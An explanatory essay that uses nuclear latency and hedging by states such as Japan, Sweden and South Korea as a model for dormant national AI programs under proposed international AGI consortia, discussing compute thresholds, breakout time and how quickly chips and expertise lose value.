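# Nuclear latency and hedging as a model for dormant national AI programs

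## Threshold nuclear states and exclusive AGI consortia

A state has nuclear latency when it has the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons but has not built them. More than thirty countries have had it at some time since the 1940s, usually alongside a civilian nuclear industry, and about two thirds of them never built a bomb. Japan is the standard example of a state that has kept the capacity without building a bomb.

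Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) propose a treaty that would give a single international consortium the sole right to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do nearly all the economically useful work that people do. A government that signed such a treaty would still have its engineers, chips and data centers. It could maintain a dormant AI program by keeping them ready for the work it had promised not to do. No such consortium exists, so there are no dormant programs under one to study. The closest long record is that of threshold nuclear states, which have the means to build a forbidden weapon and are watched by their neighbors.

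### Fissile material and the plants that make it

A nuclear weapon uses an explosive chain reaction in fissile material, which in practice is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021), collecting enough of this material is the hardest step in building a bomb. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons therefore concentrate on enrichment and reprocessing, the two industrial processes that can supply it.

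Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the useful isotope, uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. To enrich it, engineers turn the processed ore into a gas and feed it through centrifuges, which raise the share of uranium-235 a little at each pass. Most power reactors need fuel at only 3 to 5 percent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that fuel of this grade poses no weapons threat, because the mass needed to sustain a chain reaction would be too large to deliver. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 percent and as weapon-grade above 90 percent. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, about 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium is enough for a first-generation bomb. A bomb made from 20 percent material would take far more.

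A plant that makes fuel for power stations has already done most of the enrichment that a bomb requires, and centrifuges of the same type can do the rest. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. Ignoring losses, the centrifuges must remove about 825 of the uranium-238 atoms to raise the concentration of uranium-235 to 4 percent for fuel, and only about 167 more to raise it to 90 percent for a bomb.

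Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel while the reactor runs. A reprocessing plant has to separate it from the spent fuel before anyone can use it in a weapon or in fresh fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* rates this as easier than enrichment, since established chemistry can separate one element from another, whereas enrichment has to separate two isotopes of the same element. But spent fuel is so radioactive that the plant needs heavy shielding and remote-handling equipment.

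Power companies have ordinary reasons to want both enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment makes their fuel, and reprocessing recovers uranium and plutonium that they can reuse, although mining new uranium costs less because it is abundant. The Center's fact sheet lists both among the seven stages of a peaceful fuel cycle and adds that no stage by itself signals an intent to build weapons. A working centrifuge hall shows an inspector that a state can enrich uranium, but it is little evidence of whether the state intends to build a weapon.

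### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, sets the line between permitted and forbidden nuclear work. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party promises in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. These safeguards consist of declarations, inspections and measurements.

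In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to share equipment, materials and knowledge for that purpose. The armed states promise under Article I not to give weapons to anyone or help others make them, and under Article VI to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

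The prohibition thus applies to weapons themselves, so a state may own enrichment and reprocessing plants, train people to run them and store what they produce, as long as it declares the material and lets inspectors check it. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) stress in *Hedging Our Bets* that acquiring latency does not violate the NPT. They also mention an interpretation of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as confirming a specific right to enrich, which the NPT had left vague.

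Participants at a 2014 workshop in Washington recognized that the NPT allows a state to keep its weapons option open on purpose, according to Pilat's summary, *Exploring Nuclear Latency*. One argued that the treaty would otherwise never have entered into force or won wide acceptance. Another pointed out a gap in the inspections, since the IAEA has only a limited mandate over weapons work that involves no nuclear material.

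### Latency, hedging and breakout

Researchers measure latency in different ways. Whitlark and Mehta count a state as latent if it has an operational enrichment or reprocessing capability but has not yet used it to acquire weapons. Pilat prefers a broader definition that covers facilities, materials, money and expertise, including tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. Sagan, in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, instead looks at how quickly a government could build a weapon if it chose to. A country that would need between several months and about two years is a threshold state.

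The plant test makes it possible to count latent states. Whitlark and Mehta find 32 states that have had latent capacity at some time. Ten of them obtained nuclear weapons, another seventeen had a weapons program at some point but never obtained weapons, and only five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) had just energy programs. The total varies slightly with the coding. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, speaking at UCLA about new data he had collected, put it at 33. Lodgaard, describing Fuhrmann's book, divides the cases between 1939 and 2012 into thirteen countries with partial latency, able to make fissile material in laboratory quantities, ten with full latency, able to make enough for at least one bomb, and ten that acquired nuclear weapons.

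Twenty-two of the 32 states stopped at latency or gave it up, so the capacity does not lead inevitably to the bomb. Yet 17 of those 22 had at some point worked toward a bomb. Consistent with that, Whitlark and Mehta's statistical analysis finds that alliances, enduring rivalries and economic capacity drive states toward latency, while energy needs generally do not. However, a pattern across many countries cannot show what any one government intended.

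Hedging is a government's deliberate policy of keeping a nuclear weapons option open while putting off the decision to build weapons. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite used the idea to explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that forecasters expected in the 1960s never appeared. Many governments had reversed course, held back or hedged, which Levite credited mainly to a political climate that the United States had created.

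A state can have nuclear latency without hedging, but outsiders may not be able to tell the difference. One participant at Pilat's workshop suggested that a hedging state can be identified by its also working on capabilities beyond the fuel cycle, such as turning nuclear material into a weapon. Such work is hard to see, however. Whitlark and Mehta warn that in a tense region, even a state with no interest in weapons may struggle to convince others of this.

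Governments occasionally announce that they are hedging. By 1966, Yugoslavia had a small reprocessing facility, which gave it nuclear latency. Fuhrmann (2024) recounts in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* that in 1977 a senior Yugoslav general warned other countries that his country would build the bomb if it came under armed attack.

Breakout is the move from latent capacity to the forbidden capability, whether openly or in secret. Breakout time runs from the decision to break out until the state has the capability, and the response window is the time other parties have to detect the move and act before it succeeds. A state that needs two years and is under inspection leaves a long response window, while one that needs only a few weeks may leave none, even if it has never decided to break out.

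### Training runs and compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In a training run, computers adjust these parameters step by step until the model performs well on its training data. The size of a run is the total number of additions and multiplications it takes, known as floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

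Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, defines compute as the chips, data centers and electricity that an AI lab uses, and distinguishes three uses for it: serving customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. All three use the same chips. A data center that serves customers this week can train a new model next week, much as a centrifuge hall that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons.

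People who want to regulate AI have therefore focused on controlling compute, much as the nuclear regime controls fissile material. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue for this approach in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* because chips are physical and easy to detect, cloud companies already track how customers use them, and every AI method needs them, whatever the data or algorithm. The usual tool is a training threshold, a number of FLOP above which a training run is illegal or needs permission.

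The parallel with uranium has known weak points. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that advocates of compute controls themselves concede that chips are harder to find because they give off no radiation, and that a finished model can spread through the release of its parameters, a danger with no direct nuclear counterpart. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that a cap on training compute would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models. Hausenloy and colleagues also see this and propose lowering the threshold over time. Unlike the amount of highly enriched uranium needed for a given bomb design, the amount of compute needed for a given AI capability may fall.

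### MAGIC and "Intelsat for AGI"

The MAGIC proposal of October 2023 would give one highly secure facility a world monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else by requiring cloud-computing providers to block training runs above a set size, and would verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Because the moratorium could not last if chips were traded freely, members would also track AI chips in a directory and refuse to export them, their designs or the machines that make them to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would remain unrestricted. Signatories would share the scientific and economic gains.

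MAGIC's scientists would sign non-compete clauses that keep them out of similar projects after they leave, so a member state could not simply call its experts home and restart a dormant program with what they had learned. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to such a scheme and what laws it would need.

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a more detailed design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He called it "Intelsat for AGI" after the international organization that set up the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Forethought's *The International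 AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the plan as work in progress that the research group does not expect to pursue further.

The draft treaty sets its threshold at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. A member may train above this threshold if the project approves and overseers can verify that the new model is not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The project may change the threshold as algorithms improve. The arrangement is interim, and the treaty specifies when it ends.

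Votes would be allocated by equity, with 52 percent going to the United States, 15 percent to the other eight founders combined, and 10 percent to countries in good standing. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent, though companies among them would get no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its parameters, would need two thirds of the votes and, according to MacAskill's summary, the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If all equity carried votes, the United States and the other founders would together hold 67 percent, just over two thirds. Forethought reasons that other countries would accept a say over a few major decisions, and that the United States would accept a partnership that left it in charge from day to day.

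Countries outside the project also have reasons to comply. A non-member is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train above the threshold without permission and has not attacked members, by cyber means or otherwise. Countries in good standing receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that no one will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that are not in good standing lose all AI-related trade.

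Members can also buy frontier chips. This clause roughly parallels Article IV of the NPT, although MacAskill does not draw the comparison. Under both texts, a state that renounces the dangerous use gains better access to the equipment, which is also the physical basis of latency. Several of the proposed founders have experience of nuclear latency. Whitlark and Mehta list Canada and the Netherlands among the five energy-only cases, call Japan arguably the most advanced latent state, and note that West Germany used its latent capacity to bargain with Washington.

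A member could lawfully do much more under a threshold of 10^27 FLOP than under one of 10^24. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the AI compute of the G7 countries other than the United States at the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, against 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. An H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 79,000 of them together would take about nine hours to reach 10^24 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^27. Both times will have shortened since then as the stock of chips has grown.

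Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle-sized economies actively develop frontier models rather than keep dormant programs. These countries would pool compute and talent to build their own models alongside the American and Chinese ones, with neither a monopoly nor a ban on frontier AI.

### From AI latency to a dormant program

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, but few concern latency. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorted them into four areas: the early governance of a new technology, international security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. None of the four includes states that stop short of building the bomb as a topic.

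Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) make the comparison directly in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, arguing that Europe needs "AI latency", the capacity to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis. They argue that Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier, and that a fully sovereign set of digital technologies would by one estimate take $300 billion and ten years. But if Europe merely adopts foreign models, it has nothing to fall back on when access stops. They name Japan's nuclear industry as the clearest precedent for latency. Their five-part plan includes a program that adapts openly available models and an agreed trigger for activation, such as sudden export restrictions or the loss of a service that critical sectors rely on.

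This plan is legal and doesn't need to be secret. Europe would stay behind the frontier because of the cost, but could build the larger model as soon as its governments agreed there was a crisis. Visible readiness would even help, since a supplier gains less by cutting off customers who can replace it.

Under a consortium treaty, the same standing team, shared data centers and agreed trigger would be preparations for something the treaty forbids, and activating them above the threshold without permission would be breakout. The other members would be watching, since each gave up its own program on the understanding that the rest had done so too. Gan models an AI pause between two powers that both gain from joint restraint but are still tempted to advance in secret, so the pause holds only while each has time to respond to the other. In that model, ordinary compute growth shortens the response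 time even if neither side breaks a rule. Deliberate preparation would seem to shorten it faster, whatever its purpose. Finke similarly notes that under fixed-term agreements, developers who expect no renewal could use the remaining time to prepare, and that restrictions broad enough to prevent this would be harder to enforce.

Members would still want insurance after signing. In MacAskill's design, an ordinary member depends on a project that the United States controls in most matters, which is close to the dependence that worries Ward-Jackson and McBride. Such a member might fear losing access, the collapse of the project, or a breakout by someone else. It could prepare for any of these in good faith, but it would buy the same chips and hire the same people as a member that meant to cheat.

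The compute threshold determines how much a national team could prepare without breaking the rules. The team could keep training sizeable models openly under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, and inspectors could watch. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, many of its practice runs would be violations, so a government that wanted to stay ready would have to rely on small models and study, or train in secret.

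## How Japan and other states have hedged

To hedge for decades, a state needs five things besides a plant that can make fissile material. It needs a civilian reason to run the plant, because otherwise the cost and the suspicion become hard to bear. It has to stay within the law, so that inspectors and suppliers have no grounds to intervene. It needs a stock of fissile material or people who know how to make it. Its domestic politics must tolerate delay, with no settled majority for either building the bomb or giving up the option. Its leaders also need some idea of what event would end the delay. Japan has had all five for about half a century. Sweden gradually lost its option, and South Korea is still negotiating for the plants.

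### Levite's and Narang's accounts

Levite wrote in 2002 that a hedging state keeps, or at least appears to keep, a workable option to acquire nuclear weapons with its own technology within several weeks to a few years. The most advanced hedging states have plants that can make fissile material and engineers who could turn it into an explosive charge. A government that stops a weapons program may therefore only have moved back to a position from which it can restart. Levite warned that some of these states might do so under certain circumstances.

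The political scientist Vipin Narang divided hedging into three kinds in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022). Sagan had concluded that no general measure of latency was likely to work. As Shaw (2022) explains in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, Narang avoided this problem by asking how states pursue weapons rather than how long they would take to build them.

Narang first asks whether a state faces an acute security threat. If it does not, Narang expects technical hedging, in which the state develops useful technology and leaves the question of weapons open, as Argentina and Brazil did. If it does, the outcome depends on whether a great power has formally promised to defend it. In Narang's account, a state with such a promise, such as Japan or Germany, becomes an insurance hedger. It shortens the time it would need to build a bomb and makes building one conditional on some event, typically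 the loss of its protector.

If a threatened state has no protector, whether it builds a bomb depends on whether its leaders can agree to do so. While they disagree, the state practices hard hedging, which means staying close to being able to build one. Narang classifies Sweden and Switzerland as hard hedgers. Once the leaders agree, the state stops hedging and starts building, and most states would do this in secret because others could stop them by force or economic pressure.

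Shaw points out that Narang studied only states that had considered the bomb, so the theory cannot explain why most states never did, including some that invested heavily in nuclear technology. It also assumes that security threats are what make governments consider weapons.

### Japan's secret studies and the NPT

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Three months later, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato privately told President Lyndon Johnson that Japan should have nuclear weapons if China did, and Johnson assured him of American protection. In 1967, Sato publicly announced the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, under which Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them onto its territory.

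Sato's government meanwhile studied the option in secret. A research office attached to the cabinet commissioned a small group of academics, who reported in 1968 and 1970. They judged that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs without great technical difficulty. They advised against it because an arsenal would be expensive, alarm Japan's neighbors and divide the public, and because a small, crowded country could not survive a nuclear exchange.

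Foreign Ministry officials took a position closer to a hedge. In a 1969 internal paper, they recommended that Japan do without nuclear weapons for the time being, whether or not it joined the NPT, but keep the economic and technical potential to make them and let nobody obstruct that potential. The paper became public only in 1994.

Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976. The government wanted inspections no stricter than those that Western European states had negotiated, and some members of the ruling party were reluctant to give up the option of building nuclear weapons.

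*The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) cites a domestic law that restricts all nuclear work to peaceful purposes. In June 2026 the IAEA reported to its board that it had found no sign of diverted material or undeclared activity in Japan during 2025. Japanese governments have nevertheless held since the 1950s that the constitution does not in itself forbid a small defensive nuclear force. The legal barriers are therefore a statute that parliament could amend and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the government could leave on three months' notice.

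### Rokkasho and the plutonium stock

In 2017 Japan was the only state without nuclear weapons that was pursuing commercial reprocessing, according to The Japan Times (2017). Construction of its plant at Rokkasho, in the northern prefecture of Aomori, began in 1993 and was originally due to finish in 1997. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rokkasho redux* (2024), test runs between 2006 and 2008 revealed problems in treating the waste, and new safety standards followed the 2011 accident at the Fukushima power plant.

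*Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (Suzuki, 2023) predicted that the operator would miss its next date too, and the operator announced another delay the following August. It had postponed completion 27 times by May 2026, according to *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (Jiji Press, 2026). The current deadline is the end of March 2027. Aomori's governor expects the operator to miss it, and an official of the national energy agency told the governor in July that this was possible (*Aomori Governor Asks for a Realistic New Schedule*, Saitama Shimbun, 2026).

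Rokkasho's operator plans to separate the first 0.6 metric tons of plutonium there in the second half of fiscal 2027. It plans to reach 3.2 tons a year by fiscal 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026).

Japan already holds a large stock of plutonium from earlier reprocessing, most of it done under contract in Britain and France. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough to make one bomb after allowing for losses. The table divides the Cabinet Office's latest figures by that amount.

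| Location at the end of 2025 | Plutonium (kg) | Bombs' worth at 8 kg each (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plants in Japan | 3,781 | 470 |
| Fuel fabrication plant in Japan | 3,907 | 490 |
| Reactors and research facilities in Japan | 2,224 | 280 |
| **All sites in Japan** | **9,911** | **1,240** |
| Britain | 21,693 | 2,710 |
| France | 12,788 | 1,600 |
| **Total** | **44,392** | **5,550** |

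Japan could quickly use much less plutonium than it owns. More than three quarters of the plutonium is in Europe, and Japan could not simply collect it for a weapon. Much of the rest is mixed with uranium oxide, as powder or finished fuel, and chemists would have to separate it again. The isotopes that fission most readily make up only 67 percent of the plutonium in Japan, whereas weapon designers prefer more than 90 percent. Lower-grade material can still explode, but it gives off more heat and stray neutrons, which makes the design harder.

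The total can also rise for reasons unrelated to weapons. The plutonium stock inside Japan grew by about 1,280 kilograms in 2025, or 160 bombs' worth, although nobody in Japan separated any that year. The added plutonium came from a French plant, which had made it into fuel for two Japanese power reactors.

Even after these corrections, Japan's stock is unusual. At the end of 2024 the country held 8.6 tons on its own soil. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, the other states without nuclear weapons that report under the same guidelines, held almost none.

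Japan already has so much material that the remaining delay would come from designing, building and delivering a weapon. Narang estimated this delay at three to six months in a 2018 interview with Shellenberger, in *How Nations Go Nuclear*. Other estimates run to about two years. In 2006 the newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* reported on an internal government paper that estimated three to five years for a prototype warhead. Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as finished, since a crude device takes less work than a reliable warhead that fits on a missile.

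### The American guarantee

Losing American protection would end Japan's delay. According to Shaw's account of the book, Narang shows that Japan has told the United States this explicitly and that Washington has acknowledged it. Satoshi Morimoto, while defense minister, called the civilian nuclear program a "latent deterrent". When the security situation has worsened, leaders from all parties have hinted at acquiring nuclear weapons, and the United States has responded by reaffirming its nuclear umbrella, the promise to defend Japan with nuclear weapons if necessary.

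The United States also has a say over the material. A 1988 agreement, which renewed automatically in 2018, gave Japan advance consent to reprocess fuel of American origin. The Associated Press (2018) described growing pressure from Washington to shrink the plutonium stock, at a time when the United States was trying to persuade North Korea to disarm. The United States can thus make hedging less attractive to Japan by being a reliable protector, and harder by withholding consent.

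Domestic opinion also restrains Japan. Narang raises the possibility that Japan could not carry out its threat even if the guarantee failed, because its leaders have never shown that they could agree on building a bomb.

### Whether Japan hedges on purpose

Richard Samuels and James Schoff argue in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (2015) that the hedge is deliberate. In their account, Japanese strategists have kept the nuclear option available for decades and reconsidered it whenever conditions changed, while relying on the alliance and supporting nonproliferation. The 1969 Foreign Ministry paper is direct evidence that some officials thought this way. Morimoto's remark suggests that the idea persisted more than forty years later.

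The other reading is that the plutonium is a by-product of energy policy and bureaucratic inertia. Japan planned its fuel cycle when it expected uranium to be scarce and plutonium-fueled reactors to become common. Those reactors never arrived commercially, but funding arrangements and a lack of independent oversight made reprocessing hard to stop. Power companies pay a reprocessing fee on the spent fuel they produce each year whether or not Rokkasho runs, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explains, and they pass the cost of delays on to their customers.

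Spent fuel gives Japan another reason to continue with Rokkasho. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, reports that three plants will fill their cooling pools within five years. Power companies can send spent fuel to Rokkasho, but Aomori accepted it on the understanding that it would be reprocessed, and a 1998 agreement requires the operator to remove it if the project fails. Canceling Rokkasho would therefore send thousands of tons of spent fuel back toward pools with little room. Japan has no permanent disposal site either, yet in July 2026 the government set a target of replacing as many as 14 reactors by the 2050s, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

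The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects Japan's plutonium stock to reach as much as 45.0 tons by March 2029, although government policy is to reduce the total and to hold no plutonium without a specific purpose. Power companies plan to use about 0.7 tons a year in fiscal 2026 and 2027 and none in 2028, while the Rokkasho plant could separate up to 0.6 tons in 2027 and 1.4 tons in 2028. Newly separated plutonium takes about four years to reach a power station as fuel, so the stock has to rise for a time even if everything goes to plan.

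The delays at the Rokkasho plant are weak evidence against a deliberate hedge, because Japan already has far more plutonium than a first arsenal would need and could keep the option open without the plant. The size of the stock also does little to show that Japan is hedging, since a few hundred kilograms would be enough for that purpose.

The two readings are compatible if they explain different things. Energy policy and inertia explain the amount of plutonium and the survival of the Rokkasho plant. The 1969 paper and later statements show that some officials valued the weapons option that came with them, and so had one less reason to object. The record does not show that any government kept Rokkasho going mainly for weapons.

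### How Sweden let its option lapse

Sweden, which had no formal protector and lay close to the Soviet Union, began nuclear weapons research soon after 1945. In the Shellenberger interview, Narang said that Sweden and Switzerland sought nuclear power in large part to have the option of a bomb. Sweden's first reactor designs suited both power and weapons. They ran on natural uranium, which the country could mine, so they could produce plutonium without imported enriched fuel.

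In the 1950s senior officers called for a Swedish bomb, but the governing Social Democrats were split, and the party's women's organization campaigned against it, so Prime Minister Tage Erlander postponed the decision. The government allowed "protection research", officially the study of how to defend against nuclear attack, through which scientists also learned much of what they would need to design a weapon. Officials called the policy "freedom of action".

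Sweden's nuclear weapons option then lost military and industrial support. The armed forces worried that a bomb would take money from aircraft and other conventional weapons, and many planners came to expect American help in a war despite Sweden's neutrality. Power companies chose reactors that ran on imported enriched uranium, so civilian industry no longer funded the technology needed for a bomb. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1970. It closed its plutonium laboratory soon afterward, and in 2012 it shipped its last few kilograms of separated plutonium to the United States.

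Sweden's scientists kept their knowledge of physics when the program ended, but a later government would have had to rebuild the plants and teams. Besides the bomb itself, a deterrent would need command systems, means of delivery, early warning, secure bases and the money to sustain them all, according to a War on the Rocks article that argues for a joint Nordic deterrent. Sweden joined NATO in 2024, so any new Swedish hedge would be insurance hedging under Narang's scheme.

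### South Korea's bid for enrichment and reprocessing

South Korea has stronger security reasons to hedge than Sweden had, but fewer means to do so. After the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions in 1971, President Park Chung-hee started a weapons program and tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Washington threatened to reconsider the alliance and its support for South Korea's power reactors, and Seoul dropped the purchase in 1976. South Korea later built one of the world's larger nuclear power industries, but without commercial enrichment or reprocessing.

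The need for American consent has been South Korea's main obstacle. *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case* (Kim, 2026) reports that when the United States and South Korea revised their nuclear cooperation agreement in 2015, South Korea asked for advance consent to enrich uranium and to reprocess spent fuel of American origin, but did not get it. Japan had held advance consent to reprocess since 1988. At a summit in October 2025, Presidents Lee Jae Myung and Donald Trump agreed to widen South Korea's enrichment and reprocessing rights and to cooperate on nuclear-powered submarines.

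Park (2026) reports in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* that formal talks on carrying out the summit agreements opened in Seoul in June 2026. By mid-July, the talks on enrichment and reprocessing were moving much more slowly than expected, according to a Korean-language column by Yoo Shin-mo (2026). On 22 July, the United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that could allow enrichment on Saudi soil after a two-year joint study. Trump put the agreement in doubt the next day by requiring Saudi Arabia to normalize relations with Israel first. Kim describes the Saudi agreement as a test case for Seoul, which can hardly be satisfied with less than Washington offers a country that has no power reactors yet.

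South Korea has a civilian case for enriching and reprocessing fuel, since it imports the enriched fuel for its reactors and has to store what they discharge. Public support for nuclear weapons weakens that case. Polls regularly find that more than two thirds of South Koreans want their country to have its own. Eliot Kang, a former American nonproliferation official, warned in June that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the negotiations, as Lee (2026) reports in *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*. Japan's leaders could hint at the nuclear option because they already had the plants, but South Korea still needs permission to build them, and any such hint gives Washington a reason to refuse.

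### What leads a state to hedge

Doubt about a protector is the clearest cause of hedging in Japan and South Korea. Japan's secret studies and South Korea's weapons program both date from the years around 1970, when President Richard Nixon was telling Asian allies to do more for their own defense. Rivals' programs also matter, since China's test prompted Sato's remark to Johnson, and North Korea's arsenal has kept both countries considering whether to build nuclear weapons. But a rival's weapons are not enough to sustain a hedge, since Sweden gave up its option while the Soviet arsenal was still growing.

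Low extra cost better explains how long a hedge lasts. Japan's civilian industry paid for the plants and employed the people, so keeping the option open required no separate decision or budget. Sweden's industry stopped supporting such plants and staff once it bought enriched fuel abroad, and the hedge ended within a few years. Germany has an American security guarantee much like Japan's, but it has also let its separated plutonium run down to almost nothing, although it still has an enrichment plant.

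Four countries are too few to establish causes, and several things changed at once in each. Whitlark and Mehta's statistics cover many more states and support the same conclusion about rivalries. Their result for alliances fits the idea that allies use latency to insure themselves against abandonment better than the idea that protection simply removes the motive for it. Their result for energy needs suggests that a civilian industry makes hedging easier but doesn't make states want to hedge.

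### Hedging inside and outside a consortium

Nobody has tested whether these causes apply to AI, but they suggest how different states might respond to a consortium. A member would rely on the consortium as its protector, both to supply the advanced AI that the member had promised not to build and to stop anyone who built such AI in secret. In MacAskill's design, the United States would control most of the consortium's decisions, so a member's doubts about the consortium would largely be doubts about the United States. Japan and South Korea, both proposed founders, would depend on the United States for their AI as well as their nuclear defense.

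The member would be worse off than Japan in one respect. The American nuclear umbrella protects Japan from China and North Korea, and few people in Tokyo fear that the United States would use its arsenal against Japan. A consortium with the world's only AGI could threaten its own members, for instance by withholding access or favoring the industries of its leading state, and its own reassurances could not fully settle their fears. The member would be better off in another respect, because it could see every day whether it was getting the access it had paid for, whereas nobody can test a nuclear umbrella short of war.

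Hedging would add little cost for almost any member with a commercial AI industry. Its companies would buy chips and employ engineers anyway, particularly if the training threshold were high, much as Japan's power companies paid for its plutonium. A member that kept a dormant program in case the consortium failed it would fit Narang's description of an insurance hedger. One that felt no particular threat could become a technical hedger without its government ever deciding to hedge.

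A state excluded from the consortium would face the consortium's rival program from the first day. It would have no great power's security guarantee unless it found another patron. Forethought's plan includes a promise to respect outsiders' sovereignty, but that promise would come from the consortium they feared. In Narang's scheme, a state in this position hedges only while its leaders disagree about going further. Once they agree, it starts building, and it hides the work if others could stop it.

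Export controls like those proposed for MAGIC would make hedging and building harder for an excluded state, as American refusals have for South Korea. They would have less effect on a country that can make its own chips. Excluded states might also lack the domestic restraint that kept Japan and Sweden from going further. Japan's public remembers Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Sweden's governing party was divided over the bomb. A government that wanted to train a large AI model could present the project as ordinary industrial policy and might meet much less opposition.

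## What a dormant AI program consists of and how fast it decays

A dormant AI program would consist of chips and data centers, electricity, access to chip factories, researchers and their unwritten skills, training data, the weights (parameters) of earlier models, and permitted models that can do AI research. Little of this keeps its value for decades, unlike plutonium-239, which a state can store that long and still use because its half-life is about 24,000 years.

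Each part of a dormant AI program can break, or it can keep working but fall behind as everyone else's improves. A government that only wants a "good enough" model in an emergency mainly has to worry about breakage. One that wants to catch up with the consortium also has to worry about falling behind, which happens to most parts long before they break.

### Chips and data centers

During a breakout, a country uses its chips first for experiments that prepare for a large training run, then for the run itself, and finally to operate the finished model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips and finds that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The national totals from Abecassis and colleagues for the G7 and China add up to only 1.4 million. These totals probably leave out most of the chips, so several countries could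 train a large model faster than they imply.

Ordinary business keeps these chips running. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. A state with a dormant program would not need to keep chips idle, since customers would pay to use them until the state wanted them.

Estimates of how long a chip lasts differ because they measure different things. Operators of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, use chips intensively for five or six years and then for lighter work for several more, according to the *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Epoch AI measured how long developers keep using a chip design for the largest training runs. It counted from the chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest at the time. For five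 designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range 2.3 to 4.5. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives a useful life of only one to three years, because of wear and rapid obsolescence, and criticizes companies for spreading the cost over five or six.

A chip can lose most of its resale value and still work. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found that a used V100 cost $60 by March 2026, 99.4 percent less than at its release in 2018. The A100, released two years later, cost $1,900, down 84.2 percent. With careful software, a cluster of the $60 chips could still run a 70-billion-parameter language model.

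Old chips could give a poor state a cheap reserve of computing power. By Nvidia's ratings, about eight V100s do as much arithmetic as one H100, so 80,000 V100s would roughly equal 10,000 H100s. They would cost less than $5 million at the March 2026 price, if that many were for sale, but they would draw about 24 megawatts instead of 7. They also have much less memory and slower connections, so a large training run would be far harder on them than on H100s with the same total arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the memory on Nvidia's data center chips doubled about every 3.3 years and that computing speed grew faster.

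A state that stopped buying chips would quickly fall far behind. If the world's stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the state's share would fall to 30 percent of its original size after one year and to less than 3 percent after three. A treaty that banned large training runs might slow this growth, though companies would still need chips to serve customers.

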